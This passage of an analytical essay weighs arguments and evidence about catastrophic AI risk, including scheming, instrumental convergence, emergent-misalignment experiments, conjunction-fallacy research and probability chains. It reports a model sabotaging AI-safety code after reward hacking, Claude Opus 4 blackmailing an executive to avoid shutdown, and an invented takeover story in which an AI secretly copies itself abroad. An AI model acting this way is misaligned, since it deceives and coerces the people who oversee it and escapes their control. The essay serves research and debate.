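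The bad networks can also be built in practice. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. The resulting networks had almost perfect training scores but did little better than chance on new images. Ordinary training led to a nearby network that got 98.5% of new images right. Belrose and Pope conclude that training strongly favors some networks over others, regardless of how many of each kind exist, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

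Carlsmith agrees that the strict version of the argument is weak, but defends a looser one. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that's all we know, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob also went golfing last week, although the town has far more movie theaters than golf courses. Counting venues would have given us the wrong answer about his leisure, but that is little evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks learn addition shows that training favors some outcomes over others, but not that it disfavors schemers. To show that, Belrose and Pope would need to name a property that training favors and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but a schemer's goal could be very simple.

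A network that has merely memorized its 992 sums fails on the next problem, whereas a capable schemer would answer correctly to avoid suspicion. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argued that once an AI can scheme, almost any goal is compatible with good behavior in training, so we can't infer its goal from that behavior.

This reply assumes the AI is already a competent schemer. Simpler systems are easier to correct. In a 2023 experiment, a game-playing AI trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin somewhere random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Byrnes thinks scheming was far beyond that system and isn't sure the idea describes current language models well. So the counting argument seems somewhat persuasive for a future AI that can plan around its own training,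 but hardly at all for systems that can't.

### What different goals have in common

Instrumental convergence makes the harm predictable even though the goal isn't. Researchers have tried to prove it, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A goal is a list of how much reward each state gives the agent, and the agent always acts in the best possible way for its goal. To avoid assuming which goals are likely, they took any list of rewards, reassigned the rewards to the states in every possible way, and counted how many of the resulting goals favor each action.

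Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can stay forever in room A, in room B or in a switched-off state, and that these give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Each order represents a different goal. Being off gives the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent does best by staying on. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, staying on is best for 1,000 goals out of every 1,001. This happens because being off is just one state among many the agent could prefer, so the agent doesn't need to fear death.

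Here, an agent's power in a state means roughly the best reward it could get from there on, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues add that real AI systems are rarely optimal, that their proof covers only finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of random ones. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

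Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states with a thought experiment. It replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Perhaps agents really would go, which would give us an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a smart agent would treat all those states as much the same, so counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. I think most readers would choose the second explanation, which also weakens the original result.

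In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Sia scores every possible world by how well it satisfies her desires, and chooses the act with the highest expected score. Gallow assumes that we expect the same score for every world, that scores above and below this average are equally likely, and that knowing one world's score doesn't help us predict another's. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two, even if one involves taking over the world.

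Some biases do appear when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. She tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, if the scores follow a bell curve. In one example with three acts, she is about 38% likely to choose the one that leaves the least to chance and 29% likely to choose the one that leaves the most. In many cases she also tends to keep her current desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. She will wait unless today's prize is her favorite of the five, so she has an 80% chance of waiting.

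A preference for more choices differs from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Since roulette leads to more choices, a random Sia is more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or technology, and calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false".

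But this result depends heavily on the assumption that scores are independent. An AI that wants paperclips likes a world with a million and one paperclips almost exactly as much as a world with a million. Goals that give similar worlds similar scores are the ones for which money or electricity is useful, and Gallow's random desires almost never do this. Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal hasn't thereby failed to take the means to it.

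Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle view. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected satisfaction and that its goals are random, with no outcome favored in advance, but he allows the scores of different outcomes to be related. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it could get everything available in the other position and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands what the agent can do in every direction, as a large amount of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get it.

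Few real choices are like this, because most actions make some later options available and rule out others. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence may often be of little use in predicting what an agent will do. It is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a superintelligence might well be one.

#### How much power is enough?

These theorems concern which way an agent leans, but predicting catastrophe also requires knowing how far the agent will go. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work on convergence to support its own case, but concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

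Thorstad makes a similar point about money. It would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. For power-seeking to lead to catastrophe, an AI has to want power so much, or care about people so little, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

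Most people have scruples about robbing banks, and we can't assume an AI would have them. Whether it does depends on its training, so instrumental convergence alone isn't enough to predict harm.

### Is training more like evolution or like growing up?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 1 by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would have struggled to predict either. They expect a similar gap between what a company trains an AI to do and the goals the AI ends up with.

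In Mechanize's reply, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this is the wrong comparison. AI companies train models by **gradient descent**, which can directly adjust every number inside a network, in many small steps, so that its outputs score better. Evolution can only change the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. So evolution is more like designing a learning algorithm and then leaving it to learn on its own, and it's no surprise that the results are hard to predict.

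They think gradient descent is more like the learning that happens in a single brain, where training does produce the intended result. For example, if children grow up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can confidently predict that they will think so too.

This is a good objection to the evolution analogy, but upbringing isn't a perfect comparison either. Children start with a human brain and human social instincts, which a network lacks when training begins. A defender of premise 1 can also grant that training closely controls behavior in the situations it covers, but still worry about situations it doesn't cover, such as having the power to overrule everyone. Even people raised with good values don't always keep them when they get power.

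The two sides also disagree about what existing failures show. Yudkowsky and Soares list six, including models that cheated on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They see these as signs of "alien drives". Mechanize answers that every item on the list is distinctly human, because people cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was himself a person. These failures are also rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI every day.

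Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behavior from a chatbot is weak evidence about its goals, because companies train it until it sounds friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu respond that we could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't believe that without specific evidence.

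The cookie example is persuasive partly because we know from long experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. We have no such experience with superintelligences. On the other hand, "human, not alien" is only mildly reassuring, because a human-like taste for revenge or domination would be very dangerous in a system much more powerful than any human.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is a small piece of evidence that an AI would not misunderstand such an instruction in the way Russell described, but it doesn't show that the model would act on those values if it had the power to do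 otherwise.

### Experiments on what training produces

Three experiments from 2025 bear on the premises more directly than the analogies do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions about other topics, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

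This supports premise 1, since few people would have expected training on insecure code to produce a would-be tyrant. But when Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code and changed only the users' requests, giving a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class, the model didn't become misaligned. So the result wasn't arbitrary. The first model seems to have learned what kind of character would write such code, and a malicious assistant is a familiar character from human stories, as Mechanize would expect.

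Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports a similar result from training closer to what companies really do. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated.

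This also supports premise 1, but less than it first seems to, because the side effects surprised people and then a fairly simple change removed most of them. Mechanize describes roughly this process of finding and fixing problems. It works as long as developers can see the misalignment, but a model that hid it well would be much harder to fix.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the source of one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, gives some support to premise 3. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another version, it tried to do so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Nobody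 had told the model to protect itself. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid shutdown, so the 96% isn't an estimate of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

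## How detail makes a scenario less probable and more believable

A forecaster who is fairly sure that a powerful AI would do harm still has to decide how much detail to give about how it would happen. Each added detail can lower the probability that the whole account is right. If a story has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

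Here is an invented takeover story with ten details. A private company makes an AI, declares it safe after testing, and lends it to the government as an adviser. The AI secretly copies itself to servers abroad. It waits for a banking crisis, shuts down the phone networks, and gets the president to sign an emergency decree. Within a month, without a shot being fired, it has permanent control of the country.

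Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to an AI taking permanent control of a country. Suppose also that, if this happens, each of the story's ten details is 80% likely given the ones before it. The full story then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.80¹⁰, or about 2%. Deleting details, starting with the last, raises that probability.

| What the story still specifies | Details left | Probability |
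|---|---|---|
| The outcome and everything else | 10 | 2.1% |
| The outcome and events up to the phone shutdown | 7 | 4.2% |
| The outcome and events up to the secret copying | 4 | 8.2% |
| The outcome, the private company and the safety tests | 2 | 12.8% |
| Only the outcome | 0 | 20% |

A scenario's probability depends less on how many details it has than on how surprising each one is. Adding that the AI runs on computers leaves the probability unchanged, while adding that the takeover begins on a Tuesday reduces it by about six-sevenths.

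We can trim real forecasts in the same way. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically very soon afterward. Each belief combines a direction of change with a speed and scale. Someone who doubts the speed can drop "within a few years" from the first belief and keep the rest, and the shorter claim is at least as probable as the original.

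### Experiments on detail and belief

People often find a story more believable as it becomes more detailed. The **conjunction fallacy** is the mistake of judging a description more probable than the same description with some details removed.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

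The extra detail seems to make the scenario more believable because it fits. Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller. Yudkowsky, who now faces this kind of criticism himself, discusses a similar case in the essay *Burdensome Details*. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

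Yudkowsky suggests measuring how surprising a claim is in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the cut has one bit of surprise (a probability of 1/2) and the support for unwed mothers has four (1/16), the two together have five (1/32). But people seem to average the two, so the plausible claim makes up for the implausible one.

One objection is that people who see the two options side by side may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in a 1982 experiment with 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension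 alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Students made a similar error about floods. One group gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, while another gave a 3.1% chance to a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. Nobody in these groups saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but at least one group in each experiment must have been badly wrong.

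*Burdensome Details* also describes a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Subjects could bet that the sequence red-green-red-red-red would appear somewhere in the rolls, or that green-red-green-red-red-red would. About 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because it has a higher share of green. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green roll in front, so whenever it appears, the shorter one does too. The extra green roll makes the longer sequence only two-thirds as likely to start at any given point.

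#### Imagining and unpacking

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did.

How easy an event is to imagine also affects how likely it seems. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Imagining having the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A story about AI may therefore be persuasive because it uses familiar things such as drones and viruses, which are easier to picture than whatever a superintelligence might actually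 do.

Splitting an event into its parts, or **unpacking** it, can also raise people's estimates of its probability. In a 1994 study, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicides, the average was 32% for the single estimate, and the separate estimates added up to 53%.

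Over 90% of American deaths are from natural causes, so unpacking made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. If someone's p(doom) rises after they read a list of ways AI could kill people, we can't tell from the rise alone whether the new estimate is too high or the old one was too low.

Detail makes scenarios more believable to experts too. In research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada work through detailed scenarios in which the country broke up or held together. The probabilities they then gave to the possible futures added up to well over 100%.

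#### How well the effects replicate

Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but the size of the effect depends on how they ask the question. In one of their own studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did.

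Paying people for correct answers also reduces the error. In a 2010 study by the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin, about 58% of people who answered alone got the Linda problem wrong, but only about a third did when they were paid for a correct answer. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many people take "probable" to mean roughly "plausible". If so, they aren't making an error about probability, but that is only mildly reassuring about AI scenarios, because a reader who finds a story plausible may still come away more worried.

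Unpacking a category into specific examples has less consistent effects. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming typical causes of death hardly changed people's estimates for the whole category, and that naming unusual causes lowered them. The imagination studies are older and mostly small.

The Istanbul experiment is closest to the situation of someone reading about AI, since people who read a scenario rarely see the outcome stated on its own for comparison. But the estimates it compared were very small (0.14% and 0.47%), so we can't tell from it whether a good story could raise someone's estimate from 10% to 30%.

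### Marcus on AI 2027

Soon after the AI 2027 scenario came out, Marcus called it very effective as fiction in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* and said it reminded him a bit of the Linda problem. He wrote that people love vivid scenarios but aren't so good at estimating probabilities from them. He also thought the storytelling hid gaps in the forecast. For example, where readers might expect to learn how one of the AIs was built, the scenario describes the president and his advisers seeing an early version in a briefing.

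Marcus then tried some multiplication. He supposed that the story needs eight things to happen, that each has a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and that they are independent. The chance of all eight is then

0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^−11,

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus concluded that the chance of the story's ending coming true in the next decade, with tame human-like creatures in our place, is "indistinguishable from zero".

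The conjunction rule supports Marcus's argument that the whole story is improbable, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as his. In AI 2027, each AI helps to build the next one, so an early success makes the later steps more likely. Suppose the first step still has a 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 60% chance given the ones before. The whole story then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.6^7, or about 0.14%, which is still small but roughly 36 million times Marcus's figure.

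Splitting a claim into many steps and giving each one a low probability can make almost anything look impossible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who is skeptical that AI will kill everyone, grants this in a passage quoted in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, but he points out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. In his own estimate, he avoids assuming that the steps are independent by considering how likely each one is if the earlier safeguards have already failed.

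Marcus's calculation also covers only the story "as advertised", including its dates. He argues that a delay in one step would delay every later step, and that if any step never happened, the whole scenario would fail. A delay would make AI 2027 wrong about the timing but wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. Marcus allows that AGI could arrive within ten years, although he doubts that AIs would ever go rogue in the way the story describes.

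Marcus's criticism of the evidence is more convincing. An appendix to AI 2027 forecasts when AI will become superhuman at writing code. According to Marcus, only one of the three forecasters (one of which was a team) thought this at least 50% likely by 2027. Even if all three had been certain, the scenario's ending would also require AIs to have drives of their own and choose to get rid of people, and people to be unable to stop them.

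*Burdensome Details* describes the same problem with another speculative theory. Yudkowsky once met someone captivated by the idea that universes replicate through black holes, and that advanced civilizations manufacture black holes because universes have evolved to make them do so. Evidence that universes replicate would support only the first part of this theory, but that person had taken it as support for the whole theory. A reader of AI 2027 could similarly take a good argument about coding as support for the prediction about biological weapons.

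### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker has made a version of the psychological argument since 2018. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff) quotes an op-ed in which he wrote that people are bad at judging probabilities, especially small ones, and imagine scenarios instead. If two scenarios are equally easy to imagine, people may consider them equally probable and worry no more about a real hazard than about a science-fiction plot.

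Freitas-Groff replied that scholars of catastrophic risk know this fallacy well and work hard to avoid it, for instance by studying the science of forecasting. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that they are naive, but the Istanbul forecasters were professionals too, and they still committed the fallacy. *Burdensome Details* points out that knowing about the Linda problem mainly helps people with questions that look like it.

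By 2023 Pinker was also objecting to the length of the arguments. In remarks that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This objection relies on the conjunction rule, and it applies even to an argument with no vivid details.

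The dispute between Pinker and Alexander began on September 20, 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns our bodies into paperclips. He also thought any bets between them should be about predictions they could verify, not about which side an audience found more persuasive.

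One of Pinker's objections was that such scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander (2026) replied on October 6, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, with a shorter version of the argument. He wrote that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones, that at some point AI will become more intelligent than people, and that his argument "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

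That removes most of the details Pinker finds preposterous, and it's a good answer to the charge that Alexander depends on a peculiar theory of intelligence. But to get as far as extinction, Alexander also needs claims about what the AI would want and whether people could stop it. A short argument can depend on as many steps as a long story, and those steps lower its probability even when they're unstated.

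*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, November 23, 2026) opened with the passage from AI 2027 in which an AI infects nearly everyone and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker headed this part "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had said he would like to ask him on a stage. Pinker then reported that Alexander puts the probability of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, and noted that this was higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

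Alexander's one in five, though, covers every way that AI might cause extinction, not just this story. Someone could accept that estimate while giving the story about the drones and the chemical spray a tiny fraction of 1%. Rejecting the estimate because the story is far-fetched would reverse the Linda mistake, by treating the broad claim as if it were as improbable as the detailed one.

Pinker could answer that capable people with every reason to find a believable route to extinction wrote AI 2027, and that if this is the best they could do, perhaps there isn't one. Their failure to find one would be some evidence against the broad claim, but its strength depends on whether we should expect people to be able to describe the route, and Yudkowsky and Soares think we shouldn't.

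### Why forecasters include details anyway

Most people who write a detailed scenario don't expect it to come true exactly. A defender of AI 2027 can say that it represents many possible scenarios with the same threat model but different dates and weapons. Together, these scenarios can be far more probable than any one of them, but estimating their combined probability is a separate problem.

This reply works only if readers can tell which details are essential. In the invented takeover story, the banking crisis could be a war or an election and nothing important would change. But if the AI couldn't secretly copy itself, the company might switch it off. An author who doesn't separate these two kinds of detail lets readers define the family of scenarios so broadly that almost any disaster would count. Marcus complains that AI 2027 gives no probabilities for alternative scenarios, and such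 estimates would help readers see which details matter.

A detailed path can also give readers information they didn't have. Many people would be unsure whether 8,051 is prime, but if someone tells them that it equals 83 × 97, they can check the multiplication and be certain that it isn't prime. The factorization is a more specific claim than "8,051 isn't prime", but it is much easier to believe because it comes with a way to check it.

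The same could be true of the Istanbul forecasters. Perhaps those who were asked only about a break in diplomatic relations didn't think of Poland, and would have given a higher estimate if they had. Tversky and Kahneman recognized this explanation. If it is right, the group with the shorter question failed to imagine a likely cause, which is a different mistake from thinking that a detail makes an event more probable.

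When a scenario shows readers a route they hadn't considered, they may be right to raise their estimate of the outcome's probability. For example, someone who had assumed that an AI without a body couldn't hurt anybody might change their mind on reading that it could pay people to do things for it. They should still consider that particular story less probable than the outcome. They should also ask whether the route would work, because a route can be new to them and easy to picture but still unlikely.

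Details also give critics something to check. *Burdensome Details* recommends taking a story apart and asking of each piece, "How do we know this detail?" Its example is a forecast of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to accept an arms-control agreement, and the obvious question is why China. Marcus did this with AI 2027, in which copies of an AI work day and night producing artificial data that its makers use to keep training it. He objected that such data is easy to make for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but not for questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. He couldn't have raised that objection to the bare claim that AI will keep improving.

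A warning without detail can be hard to notice as well as hard to check. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares the ending of AI 2027 with a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year, misaligned AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved, or unable to live normally because of collateral damage such as a major war. Wennerberg thinks the post's "dry qualifiers" bury the threat.

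Shlegeris's wording is better suited to a probability, because it joins several outcomes with "or" and doesn't depend on how any one of them happens. But readers are less likely to remember it than the story of a dozen biological weapons and a chemical spray. A forecaster who wants both advantages could tell the story and then give separate probabilities for it and for the outcome.

### Do AI scenarios change people's estimates?

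No published experiment seems to have measured how reading AI 2027, or any similarly detailed AI scenario, changes how likely people think a catastrophe is. Marcus and Pinker are extrapolating from Linda, Poland and similar cases.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on news headlines, published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI's existential risks increased concern about catastrophe, though participants remained more worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Headlines contain hardly any detail, so the experiments don't show how including specific months and methods in a scenario affects people's concern.

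A version of the Istanbul experiment could test whether a detailed scenario persuades readers through its information or its storytelling. Researchers could give one group a full scenario, a second a plain list of the same routes to disaster, and a third only the outcome, then ask everyone how likely the outcome is. If the full scenario raised estimates no more than the list did, readers would probably be responding to the information in it. If it raised them much more, the storytelling would account for some of the increase, as Marcus suspects.

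## Combining steps and scenarios into one risk estimate

Any detailed story about AI catastrophe is improbable, so a forecaster who wants the total risk has to combine many stories. One way is to find the steps that all the stories share and multiply the probability of each step given the ones before it. The other is to list separate routes to disaster and add up their probabilities, allowing for overlap. Each method has its own typical mistakes, and the same person can get very different totals from the two methods.

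In a chain, the conjunction rule requires each step's probability to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worked through the best-known chain. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the running product.

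| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
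| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth premise, that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, is more plausible given the earlier premises than it sounds alone. If companies badly want these systems, and safe ones are much harder to build than ones that only look attractive, somebody will probably use a dangerous one. Carlsmith gives the other 35% mostly to the possibility that smaller accidents or ordinary self-interest lead people to act in time.

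In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Modest increases in several premises can produce a change that large. If we raise the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product doubles to 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The chain is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the same six premises. Their medians in May 2023, which Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first three multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so the superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that people would build such systems and struggle to make them safe.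 But if those three premises are true, Carlsmith's remaining figures give a 25% chance of catastrophe, while theirs give 0.5%. They mostly expected people to stop the damage before it grew into a permanent loss of power.

### Five ways to escape

Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of five steps in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Each step is a way of avoiding catastrophe, with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, quotes them in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*:

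- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better methods make them safe where ordinary training doesn't (70%).
- An AI tries something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
- The AI can't defeat humanity even then (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, which gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

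Most of the optimism comes from the two 70% figures. If both were 40%, the total would be 10.4%. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the first step covers any time until the very distant future, so the estimate covers a longer period than Carlsmith's.

The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of people using AI to cause a similar disaster at about 8%. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 10%, and most of it comes from human misuse, which is outside the chain.

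### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks it is misleading to estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. In one post he calls this the **multiple-stage fallacy**, because multiplying moderate probabilities for enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, from a "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying these gives at most 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. At 50% each, the last two would have left him a 25% chance, but according to *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, prediction markets put his chance at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

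The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence against the 2% forecast than Trump's win, because one surprising win doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. The gap shows that the later stages were much easier for a candidate who had already passed the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 going into the last two stages, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already passed the first four.

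Yudkowsky breaks the fallacy down into three errors: failing to update enough on the earlier stages having happened, treating a stage as necessary when events could go around it, and being reluctant to give very high probabilities. As an example of the third, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other to match the market, and those numbers would have seemed too high to anyone who had read about overconfidence.

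The post also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter who had worked on forecasting tournaments said the top forecasters there divided questions into stages all the time.

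Another commenter defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason such as cryonics having become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop a way to revive people. It is very hard to adjust the probability of each step for the success of earlier ones when there are dozens of steps.

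Harms makes a similar criticism of the 2.6%, and doubts that Bentham's Bulldog avoided the fallacy just by saying that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. Harms especially objects to giving each step a cautious, middling probability because the future is uncertain. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time for a century, and gives each year 99% because that seems reasonable. They would get a 63% chance that everyone dies (1 − 0.99^100) without learning anything about AI. So splitting a question into many steps can push p(doom) up as well as down.

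The superforecasters' median for Carlsmith's whole argument was 1%, but their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. That gap may reflect the fallacy, but part of it could come simply from multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. Each multiplies correctly, and they get 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

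Carlsmith lists much the same biases in his report. He also points out that using fewer premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky. Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, so any error must come from the probabilities people assign.

### How much dependence matters

Suppose a catastrophe requires ten safeguards to fail. The forecaster doesn't know whether the companies and governments in charge are careless or competent, and gives each possibility 50%. If they are careless, each safeguard has a 99% chance of failing. If they are competent, each has a 50% chance. The probability that all ten fail is

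0.5 × 0.99^10 + 0.5 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

A forecaster who considers each safeguard separately will find that each has a 74.5% chance of failing, the average of 99% and 50%. Multiplying the chances for all ten safeguards gives 0.745^10, or about 5%. This estimate is too low by a factor of more than eight, even though 74.5% is correct for each safeguard.

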